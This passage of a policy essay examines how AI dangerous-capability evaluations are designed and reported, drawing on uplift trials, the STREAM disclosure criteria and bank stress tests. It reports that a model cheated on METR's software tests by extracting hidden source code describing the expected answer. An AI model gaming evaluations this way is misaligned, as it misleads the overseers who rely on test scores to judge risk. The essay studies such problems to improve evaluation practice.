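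| A search engine | 5% | 2 | 5 | about 430 |
| Models already released | 8% | 1.25 | 2 | about 3,200 |

The first comparison exaggerates the danger, because almost any attacker can search the internet. A search engine without AI is the right baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed the risk. Evaluators need to block AI features explicitly, though, since ordinary search results now include them. Even then, four people in Hong and colleagues' internet group reported occasionally using AI for help with the study.

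Comparing a new model with released models measures only what the new model adds, and small additions can accumulate. If five successive releases each raise the success rate by a quarter, the rate roughly triples. A trial with 100 people per group would have less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting the first of those increases. A trial that can include three groups should therefore have a search-only group and a group using an older model, alongside the group using the new one.

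### What developers have tested

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared seven developers in July 2025. Its *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the others, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) also lists trials by OpenAI and Meta, so the institute probably counted only tests of models that were current at the time. OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, 25 per condition, and found a statistically insignificant ratio of 1.15 on research tasks related to biological threats. Meta reported no significant effect on planning chemical or biological attacks, and did not give the number of participants.

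Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe several kinds of human trial. The table includes one chemical trial because it uses the same scoring scale.

| Model and task | Participants with the model | Comparison | Scoring | Result that would count as notable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: protocol for a known virus, 16 hours | 12 biologists with PhD-level training | 6 with internet only; 10 with Opus 4.6 | 96-point rubric with 18 possible critical failures | Average below 1.8 critical failures |
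| Mythos Preview: catastrophic scenario, up to 16 hours | 10 biologists with PhD-level training | Results from earlier models | External experts | One credible plan that owes much to the model |
| Mythos 5: catastrophic scenario | 5 teams of a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | None described | 0–4 help scale, external experts | None stated |
| Mythos 5: new chemical agent | 7 chemists with PhDs | 3 with internet only | 0–4 help scale, external experts | None stated |
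| Mythos 5: protecting a crop from disease, 16 hours | 3 teams with generalist biologists | 3 teams with specialists, also using the model | Independent experts | None stated |
| Mythos 5.1: protecting a crop from disease, 16 hours | 3 teams with generalist biologists | 2 teams with specialists, also using the model | Independent experts | None stated |

In the protocol trial, any one critical failure would have ruined the procedure. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group. An earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to finish instead of three, although everyone had 16 working hours, so even trials by one developer may not be fully comparable.

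The average is also an odd basis for the decision, because an attacker needs only one working protocol. None of the 12 participants wrote a flawless protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. But even if 22 percent of such people could write a flawless protocol, a group of 12 would include none of them about one time in 20.

These participants also had much more training than the undergraduate-level person in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. If biologists with PhD-level training fail, undergraduates will probably fail too. If the biologists succeed, that is weaker evidence that undergraduates would, since the biologists may catch errors that an undergraduate would miss.

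The crop exercise instead gives participants a beneficial task that needs similar expertise. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Anthropic called this the strongest signal from any single evaluation that the model might meet the company's threshold for new weapons, which depends on whether AI can replace scarce specialists. If all six teams were equally good, the top two would both be generalists one time in five, so the result doesn't show that the generalists were better. But even equal performance would be worrying, because specialists should normally do better.

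The exercise cannot show how much of this was due to the model, because no team worked without it. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody tested this estimate. In the repeat with Mythos 5.1, specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart.

Anthropic decided that neither model crossed the threshold. It said this was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and based the decision mainly on the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. It also restricted access to the biological abilities of both models. None of the human tests Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1 included a comparison group working without the model. Anthropic's policy allows it to skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, if it thinks the trials are unlikely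 to change the assessment.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with the verdict but objects that it depends heavily on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts. It also criticises Anthropic for disclosing no outside check of the chemical and biological findings. Rules based on expert ratings are fragile when panels are small. In April, Anthropic said it would treat top ratings from a third of the experts, with a minimum of three experts, as a meaningful sign that a model might help create new weapons. On a panel of three, that rule would require all three to give the top rating.

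### A proposal for standard uplift trials

Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology want every developer to measure uplift in the same way. Their table of past trials shows why, since results for the same model vary between trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a statistically significant uplift ratio of 2.1 in one trial of written plans, an insignificant 1.5 in another, and 1.32 on a different virology task.

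Their design has three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. The main measure is the uplift ratio *U*, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. A second ratio compares people with AI to either people alone or AI alone, whichever performs better. The AI-only condition improves on most existing trials because it can show whether novices gain a lot from a model but still do worse than the model does by itself, as Zhang and colleagues found. In that case, better training for users could increase the danger without any change to the model.

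*U* depends on how a task is scored, so Vaccaro and colleagues claim too much when they argue that it allows comparisons across tasks because it has no units. In Anthropic's protocol trial, people using Opus 4.6 had 1.53 times as many critical failures as those using Mythos Preview. If graders instead count avoided failures, Mythos Preview users had 1.20 times as many as Opus 4.6 users. Developers could report either number from the same data unless a standard also fixes the scoring.

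When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio *U* as infinite and want this to trigger the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense if the task is impossible without AI. But if one person in 20 succeeds with the model and none in 20 without it, *U* is infinite because of a single success, which could easily be luck. The rule should therefore also depend on the number of successes and the range of plausible values for *U*.

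Their statistical rules are stricter than current practice. They say a trial should have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They suggest a fivefold increase as an example. From a baseline of 6.6 percent, detecting that increase takes about 53 people per group, fewer than Hong and colleagues had. Detecting a doubling would take about 526. The number of people needed therefore depends much more on the chosen effect than on the required power. A trial designed around a fivefold increase would miss a tripling about half the time.

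A developer that wants to claim safety would also have to show that the effect is smaller than a limit set beforehand, not just report no significant difference. The interval for Hong and colleagues' main result ends at 2.62, so the result could support such a claim for the 2025 models if the limit were five, but not if it were two. Vaccaro and colleagues also want evaluators to register their plans in advance, in a secure repository run by a government AI institute, so that nobody can choose the analysis after seeing the data.

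Romero-Severson and colleagues reject formal hypothesis tests for these studies because they think people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. They prefer detailed records of where each person succeeds or gets stuck. Such records are clearly valuable, since the intermediate steps in the 153-person trial were more informative than the nine people who completed the core tasks. But description alone cannot establish whether a model crosses a numerical threshold, or which of two models helps more. A large trial with tasks divided into steps can provide both detailed records and statistical evidence.

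The validation of proxy tasks is the least developed part of the proposal. Vaccaro and colleagues would rate each task on 18 characteristics, such as its complexity and the knowledge it requires, and calculate how similar the proxy is to the harmful task. A second formula converts similarity into the probability that the proxy is valid. In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives a probability of 0.88. They state that the values in this formula are only illustrative. These values should not be reused, because they give a probability of 0.68 even when the similarity is zero.

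The minimum standard for a valid proxy is also unsettled. In one place the paper sets a minimum correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, which would explain about 6 percent of the variation, but in another it suggests that a proxy should explain more than 25 percent. Evaluators can check either standard only on pairs of safe tasks, since nobody can run a trial of the real attack, so they would still have to assume that the relationship holds for the harmful task.

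The time required is the main obstacle to regular laboratory trials. A repeat of the 2025 trial with 317 people per group would take up to 99,000 hours of participants' time. Developers released two new models during the eight weeks of the original trial, and the results came out six months after it ended. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running new human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is alarming. That could work once there are enough comparable trials, but their table contains only nine ratios from five studies. Those studies differ in their tasks, scoring and participants, and none took place in a laboratory.

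## How undisclosed assumptions change the result

Two uplift trials of the same AI model can give quite different results, partly because they use different tasks, participants and scoring. Tests without human volunteers have the same problem. Readers often cannot see the effect of these choices because developers publish only some of them with their scores.

### Six inputs to a score

A test result *r* depends on at least six things:

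*r* = *f*(*m*, *c*, *e*, *h*, *g*, *k*)

Here *m* is the model, *c* the scenario, *e* the elicitation, *h* the harness, *g* the safeguards and *k* the scoring rule. A difference between two developers' published results is evidence about their models only if the other five inputs match. With three reasonable options for each of those five, a single model has 3⁵, or 243, possible results, of which a developer usually publishes one.

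Any of the six assumptions can change a score. On AISI's cyber range, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better than an earlier one. On other simulated networks, AI attackers did worse once researchers added defenders.

Safeguards usually lower a score, because the model refuses some of the tasks. But in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. They suspect that training a model not to refuse can damage its abilities. So a reader who knows only that the safeguards were on can't be sure whether the score is too low or too high.

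### How METR got three answers for one model

METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

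| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

The rule changes the time horizon by changing the success rate on long tasks. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30, 50 or 70 percent under the three rules in the table, so its time horizon is below, exactly or above 16 hours.

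The estimates are also unstable because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

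METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, mostly because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones.

METR's tasks are software work and do not test a specific danger, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities must also decide whether to count shortcuts as failures. The right rule depends on whether an attacker could use the same shortcut. A real attacker would have no scoring files to copy an answer from, but might be able to break into a neighbouring machine. A developer that counted both shortcuts as failures could underestimate the danger, and it could publish only its equivalent of METR's 11.3 hours without saying anything false.

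### How two harnesses changed GPT-6 Astra's score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. It doesn't test a specific danger either. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) compares the model's scores under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

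The best scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, came from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the full results are more informative than these two scores alone.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
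| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The gap between the two harnesses' scores ranges from 36 to more than 80 points, so no single correction converts one to the other. Raising the effort from low to max adds 45 points with the Standard harness and less than one point with the Provider Adapter. The model also did better with effort set to none than to low. Two developers could accurately report scores of 17.5 percent and 99.9 percent for the same model.

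The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. An evaluator who assumes that only a rich attacker could get the higher score would be wrong in a case like this.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, as it does in its own products.

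This is a developer's account of a test on which it wanted a high score. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is more convenient, so the developer would have less reason to look for settings that raise it. A memory setting could also have a large effect on the score in such a test, especially on a long cyber range.

Many news reports, including TNW's own, also compared scores from different harnesses, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. They set Astra's 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, so the gap between the two models is still large, but it is 54.9 points instead of 92.1. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results for both harnesses.

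### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have tested models together to find out how such choices affect results. Their International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in 2024, includes nine countries and the European Union, and has published three joint exercises. The network reports that in the second, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 tasks for AI agents.

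The third exercise concerned agents that use tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the exercise was meant mainly to improve test methods, not to measure the models. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity.

The pass rates in the fraud and leakage tests depended on several decisions about test design and scoring. Some of the original datasets used a language model to simulate the agent's tools, so the same action could produce different responses. The institutes wrote fixed tools instead to make results comparable across languages. They also had to decide what counted as safe. An agent that refused a harmless request failed, and so did one that couldn't operate the tools needed for an ambiguous request. A low pass rate could therefore reflect needless refusals or poor tool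 use as well as harmful behaviour.

The pass rate also depends on whether the denominator includes tasks that nobody could assess. Seah and colleagues include them, dividing passes by all tasks. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and has technical problems in the other 10, its pass rate is 60 percent by this definition and 67 percent if those 10 are excluded.

Participants in the joint exercise did not always run the same test. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests, while other members translated tasks and checked outputs. France and South Korea ran their own variations. In the cybersecurity part, three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

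*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes that led each of the three exercises also ran the models. Kenya wrote tasks and tools for the third exercise, but no published document shows that it ran a model. An institute that contributes tasks may still be unable to check whether the result holds with a different harness.

Measuring how much results depend on the laboratory requires several laboratories to run the same specification independently. Suppose five laboratories each test the same model 50 times and find success rates of 30, 34, 44, 52 and 60 percent. The average is 44 percent. If the rates differed only by chance, their standard deviation would be about √(0.44 × 0.56 / 50), or 7 percentage points. The observed standard deviation is 12.4 points. Because variances add, differences between the laboratories account for about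 √(12.4² − 7.0²), or 10 points. More runs at each laboratory would reduce only the 7 points due to chance.

In July 2026 the network, now called NAAIMES, completed its first guidance document, which is for third-party evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers comparability both in how a model produces its outputs and in how evaluators score them. The network plans further guidance with particular attention to agents, for which the harness matters most.

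### Identical portfolios and different risks

Bank supervisors had a similar problem with private risk models. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and trades count for more. Supervisors allow many large banks to calculate these weights with their own models, so a low total may reflect safe assets or a model that understates risk.

In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, tried to separate the two explanations by giving banks identical hypothetical portfolios. In the first exercise, 15 banks calculated capital requirements using their own models, and the results for one diversified portfolio ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. In a second exercise later that year, results generally varied more for complex trades.

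In another exercise in 2013, thirty-two banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies as borrowers. They mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. The Committee calculated how much each bank's capital ratio would change from an assumed 10 percent if the bank replaced its own risk weights with the group's median. The ratio could change by as much as two percentage points in either direction, although for 22 of the banks the change was no more than one point.

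Despite these differences, the banks' reports had some value. The Committee estimated that up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights across a larger group of banks came from real differences in their assets. But it found that banks' public disclosures contained too little information for investors to tell real differences from differences in method.

As a remedy, the Committee agreed in 2017 to set a floor under a bank's total risk-weighted assets. The floor rises in stages to reach 72.5 percent of the total under a standard method by 2028. At that level, if a bank's model gives €50 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The floor limits how much a lenient model can reduce the total, but it does not make all models agree. It can also make a bank with unusually safe assets hold more capital than it needs.

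An AI regulator could similarly require every developer to run a reference test with a fixed harness, budget and scoring rule. The developer would still run its own tests, and the more worrying result would count. This would prevent a developer from getting a reassuring verdict by weakening its private test. However, the regulator would have much less evidence than bank supervisors do for setting the reference test at the right level. Supervisors can eventually compare banks' estimates with actual defaults, but there are few or no catastrophes against which to check an AI test.

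### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications. If the experts found them inadequate, regulators could stop the developer from training the model further or deploying it in certain ways.

For a model that already exists, they name three assumptions:

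| Assumption | Misuse by people | Harm by a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Possible to justify, but difficult for attackers such as states | Much harder, because the model may find routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the harmful one | Possible, if evaluators know the routes as well as attackers do | No clear way to justify it |
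| Evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability | Possible, if they have better access than attackers | No clear way to justify it |

Developers also use tests on today's models to predict when future ones will become dangerous, which adds seven assumptions. Two extend the first two assumptions in the table to future threats and to early warning signs. The third is that evaluators adequately elicit those signs. The fourth and fifth are that the signs appear before the danger does, and that the gap between them is large enough for a test to catch the signs. The last two are that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate.

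Tests can easily miss the gap between a warning sign and the danger it precedes. Suppose the warning sign appears at some amount of training compute and the danger at twice that amount, but the developer tests only each time compute has grown fourfold. If the timing of the tests is effectively random, the chance that one of them falls in the gap is log 2 / log 4, or 50 percent. In practice, nobody knows how large the gap is. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify claiming that they track the causes of progress, but that nobody can currently give a robust argument for the size of the gap.

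Their rule is very strict. They want an assumption about a high-risk system to hold with very high probability, and they believe that many assumptions cannot yet meet a suitable standard. A regulator that applied the rule literally might have to halt much of the work on advanced models. A regulator unwilling to do that would probably accept weaker justifications, and the review could become a formality.

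Declaring assumptions takes little effort and is useful even without the halt, because it lets another evaluator test the ones that look doubtful. OpenAI already does something related in private. Before the June evaluation, it gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims. The list, which Barnett and Thiergart describe as incomplete, needs at least a separate entry for the scoring rule, the assumption that made the largest difference in METR's test.

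### The 28 criteria of STREAM

STREAM is a more detailed standard for what a developer should disclose. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks, with feedback from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and further requirements for a full point.

| Group | Criterion | Minimum | Added for full credit |
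|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Threat model | Ability tested, type of actor, route to misuse | Why the test is suitable; major limits |
| | Meaning of scores | Whether a score is strong evidence either way | Score ranges that would show the ability is present or absent; whether set beforehand |
| | Example | One question and answer, redacted if necessary | Whether it is representative |
| Construction and scoring | Number of items | Items used | Size of the full test and choice of subset |
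| | Answer format | Format, such as multiple choice | Unusual scoring details; changes to the designer's method |
| | Answer key | Who wrote it | Quality checks |
| | Human graders | Qualifications and affiliation | Number and recruitment |
| | Human grading process | Instructions; whether graders knew whose answers they saw | Graders per item; how they settled disagreements |
| | Human agreement | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic |
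| | Automated grader | Underlying model | Any modifications |
| | Automated grading process | Instructions and basis for scores | Example prompt; how repeated grades become one score |
| | Check on automated grader | Whether the developer compared it with experts or another grader | Level of agreement, or why there was no check |
| Elicitation | Model version | Versions tested, and whether one matches the released model | Estimated difference in ability if none does |
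| | Safeguards | Which were active; attempts to bypass them | Rigour of the attempts, or why there were none |
| | Elicitation methods | Prompts, sampling, tools and harness | Detailed methods, including time or token limits |
| Model performance | Main scores | Suitable summary statistics | Exact figures; reason for choosing them |
| | Uncertainty | Confidence interval or similar measure | Number of runs |
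| | Other test conditions | Results under major variations, or a statement that there were none | Exact figures, or why there were none |
| Baseline | People tested | Number and qualifications | Recruitment and likely bias |
| | Their scores | Summary statistics | Uncertainty; differences from the model's test |
| | Their conditions | Time and resources | Incentives; time actually spent |
| | No human baseline | Reason for leaving it out | Supporting details |
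| | Alternative comparison | Another way to interpret the score | Why it is valid; main uncertainties |
| Interpretation | Conclusion | Judgement of ability and risk; effect on decisions | Weight of each test; other evidence |
| | What would change it | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this beforehand |
| | Forecast | Likely improvement in the near future | Reasons; when the model family may reach a threshold |
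| | Time for review | Some indication of time before release | Rough figure |
| | Disagreements | Whether there were notable ones | What they were and how the developer handled them |

No single benchmark needs to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For a test with human graders and a human baseline, 23 apply. If the test's report fully meets 12, partly meets 6 and misses 5, it gets 15 of 23 points, or 65 percent. McCaslin and colleagues would still consider the report insufficient for independent scrutiny, because they want a report to meet every applicable criterion fully. The percentage is more useful for tracking improvement than as a pass mark.

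The criterion on other test conditions is the most relevant to the METR and ARC Prize cases. A developer that published only Astra's score with the Standard harness would have to disclose whether it had tried any major alternatives, but it could earn full credit without trying one if it explained why. STREAM also has no separate criterion for cheating, so a developer would have to recognise its own treatment of cheating as an unusual scoring detail.

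The STREAM standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a high score does not mean that a test was good or a model safe. The invented developers Alder and Birch could both get full marks even if they tested different attackers. Readers could see the mismatch in their reports, but to get comparable results, the two companies would also have to agree on a scenario specification.

Nobody seems to have publicly scored 2026 model reports against STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues tried out draft criteria on several real reports, then illustrated the method with a stylised one. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 different criteria, with overall scores from 8 to 34 percent. Those scores are weak evidence of how well the companies report individual tests.

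### Who should see which details

Publishing some tests in full would be a mistake. A detailed biological question may help an attacker, and so may a description of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards. Questions on the public internet can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes those models' scores meaningless. Full publication can also reveal commercial secrets, such as how a developer builds its harness.

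Several proposals would show different audiences different amounts of information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who need to fix the problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) has a public tier, a tier for trusted experts, and a private tier.

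The two proposals differ mainly in how they treat details that might be dangerous. The Canadian post recommends transparency by default, with specific exceptions. The Forum's proposal, which covers biological tests, widens access only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. That caution is reasonable for information about pathogens, but much less so for the number of attempts or the treatment of cheating, because those details would help little in building a weapon.

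The details could be divided as follows:

| Detail | Reason to withhold it | What the public could see | What auditors or governments could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, attempts, budget, treatment of cheating | Usually none | Everything | Everything |
| Harness | Trade secrets | Main features; scores with a standard harness | Code and settings |
| Test questions | Danger; use in later training | Number, type and a redacted example | Full test |
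| Methods of bypassing safeguards | Attackers could copy them | Effort spent and success rate | Methods |
| Technical details of the attack | Attackers could copy them | General type of attack and scale of harm | Full scenario, for those with a need to know |

To connect the public and private versions, STREAM lets a developer leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms this in the published report. For elicitation, for example, the party could confirm that the effort was rigorous without revealing how to repeat it.

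Auditors need privacy too, because a developer may be able to see private questions sent through its systems and prepare its next model for the same test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' privacy particularly poorly. Governments also have to decide what to tell one another. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recommends that the British and American AI safety institutes share some categories of information with the wider network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

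Too much secrecy makes even a sound verdict hard to trust. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the White House should keep some details of its model evaluations classified. But it warns that without an explanation, people may suspect that a company won approval through political connections, or that a model was rejected just as arbitrarily.

An auditor can reduce that suspicion only if it is free to publish unwelcome conclusions. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and says it changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A better agreement would let the developer remove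 specific secrets, but not remove the auditor's verdict or hide that something was removed.

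## What bank and insurance stress tests offer

Bank supervisors test all the large banks against the same imaginary recession, which makes the results easier to compare. The US Treasury does something similar with insurers, which estimate each year what an imaginary terrorist attack would cost them. Several writers want to adapt these methods to AI.

### How a bank stress test works

A bank's capital is roughly what its shareholders would have left if the bank sold everything it owned and paid its debts. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before its depositors or taxpayers are at risk. Supervisors divide capital by risk-weighted assets to get a capital ratio, which lets them compare banks of different sizes.

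A stress test estimates how far that ratio would fall in a crisis. Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study of bank stress tests, describes the usual procedure, which has five steps:

1. The supervisor writes a scenario, with figures for unemployment, house prices, share prices and so on.
2. Each bank supplies data on its loans, investments and income.
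3. The supervisor's model uses the scenario and the data to estimate the bank's losses and income.
4. The supervisor works out the bank's capital ratio after those losses.
5. If the ratio is too low, the bank usually has to build up capital by paying less to its shareholders.

For example, a bank with capital of 120 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000 has a capital ratio of 12 percent. If it loses 60 and earns 20 in the scenario, its capital falls to 80. If its risk-weighted assets stay the same, its ratio falls to 8 percent. The bank passes because the US minimum for the main capital ratio is 4.5 percent.

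The result still affects how much capital the bank must hold in normal times. US supervisors add a buffer to the minimum, based mainly on how far the ratio fell in the test. Leaving aside dividends and some surcharges, this bank needs a ratio of 8.5 percent (the 4.5 percent minimum plus a buffer of 4 points), and it has 12. A bank whose ratio fell by the same amount from 7.5 percent would end the test at 3.5 percent. It would need to raise capital equal to one percent of its risk-weighted assets to reach 8.5 percent.

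A graduated buffer makes small errors in the test less important. If the first bank's losses were really 62, its requirement should have been 8.7 percent instead of 8.5. Most AI developers' thresholds are all-or-nothing, so an equally small error in a model's score can reverse the decision.

### How severe the recession is

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has a written rule for how severe the recession in its stress tests should be. *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) sets a rise in unemployment of 3 to 5 percentage points, or in most cases more if that is needed to reach at least 10 percent. Unemployment was 4.5 percent before the 2026 test, so the Fed used a rise of 5.5 points to reach 10 percent.

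The 2019 rule for house prices also has two parts: the ratio of house prices to income per person falls by 25 percent or to its lowest point after the 2008 crisis, whichever is the bigger fall. Suppose that low point was 90. If the ratio is now 100, reaching 90 would take a fall of only 10 percent, so the ratio falls by 25 percent instead. If the ratio is now 140, it has to fall by 36 percent to reach 90.

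Both rules tend to make the scenario harsher in good times than in bad. If the scenario became harsher during a slump, banks would need more capital just as they were losing it, and might cut lending when the economy most needed it.

Severity still has several dimensions, as the Federal Reserve (2026) shows in its comparison of two years' scenarios.

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
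| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in economic output | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |

A bank that mostly lends to home buyers would probably do better in the 2026 scenario, and one that lends to office developers would probably do worse. The Fed also keeps some discretion, and it set several flexible values in or near the most severe third of their proposed ranges, according to its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026).

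The Fed has since changed its rules, so these figures may not apply in 2027. The Fed's board approved the changes by six votes to one in September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will use whichever causes the larger loss at each bank, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, argued that they would significantly weaken the test.

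An AI regulator could also write a two-part rule. For example, the rule could give the simulated attacker at least $10,000, plus the best AI tools on public sale on the day of the test. The definition would then keep up with progress in AI, though the regulator would still have to justify the $10,000.

### The 2026 results

In June 2026, the Fed estimated that 32 large banks would together lose about $708 billion in its scenario. Their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent, and every bank would stay above the minimum.

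The results for individual banks varied widely. American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake* reports that the ratio fell by 0.1 percentage points at Synchrony Financial and 8.2 points at Deutsche Bank's US business. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) attributes such differences to the banks' assets, businesses, income and expenses. That explanation is easier to accept than a similar one would be for AI models, because every bank faced the same recession and was assessed with the same supervisory models, although banks with large trading or custody businesses faced extra shocks.

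Comparing one year with another is harder. The fall of 1.6 points in 2026 was smaller than in recent years, but the banks had not necessarily become safer. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the 2025 and 2026 totals are not fully comparable, because only 22 banks took part in 2025. Interest rates also fell less in the 2026 scenario, which raised the banks' projected interest income but reduced the projected gains on some of their bonds.

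The 2026 test also had little immediate effect on the banks, because the Fed had decided in February to leave their buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones using models that took account of public comments.

### Who runs the model

In the US test, the Fed uses its own models to estimate every bank's losses. In the European Union's test, which the European Banking Authority coordinates, banks estimate their own losses using the same scenario and the same detailed rules. The rules limit how optimistic the banks can be. For example, a bank generally cannot assume it would shrink its loan book to avoid losses. Supervisors then check the estimates and can challenge them.

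Suppose two banks have identical assets, capital of 120 and income of 20 during the crisis, and that their true losses would be 90.

| | Estimated losses, first bank | Estimated losses, second bank | Resulting capital ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks use their own models | 40 | 60 | 10% and 8% |
| Supervisor uses one model | 60 | 60 | 8% and 8% |
| What would really happen | 90 | 90 | 5% and 5% |

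The supervisor's model treats the two banks equally but is wrong about both. When banks use their own models, a single mistake is less likely to affect all of them, and the banks may know their assets better than the supervisor does. But banks have a reason to prefer low loss estimates, and the exercises with identical hypothetical portfolios showed how much their models can differ.

Both designs have rough equivalents in AI testing. When AISI runs models from several developers on the same cyber range, it acts somewhat like the Fed. Developers that ran a common scenario specification themselves would be closer to the European design. A government institute is more impartial, but a developer may know better how to get its own model to perform at its best.

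A regulator could use both. Judge points out that banks also run their own tests, from which supervisors can learn something about the quality of a bank's risk management. Similarly, if an institute found that a model completed a cyber range in 70 percent of runs and the developer reported 30 percent under the same specification, the regulator would learn something about the developer's testing and could then look into the tests that only the developer had run.

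### Why people believed the 2009 test

The first US test of this kind took place in early 2009, during a financial crisis. The government examined the 19 largest banks and published results for each. It found that ten banks needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. The test helped to restore confidence, even though this news might have made investors panic.

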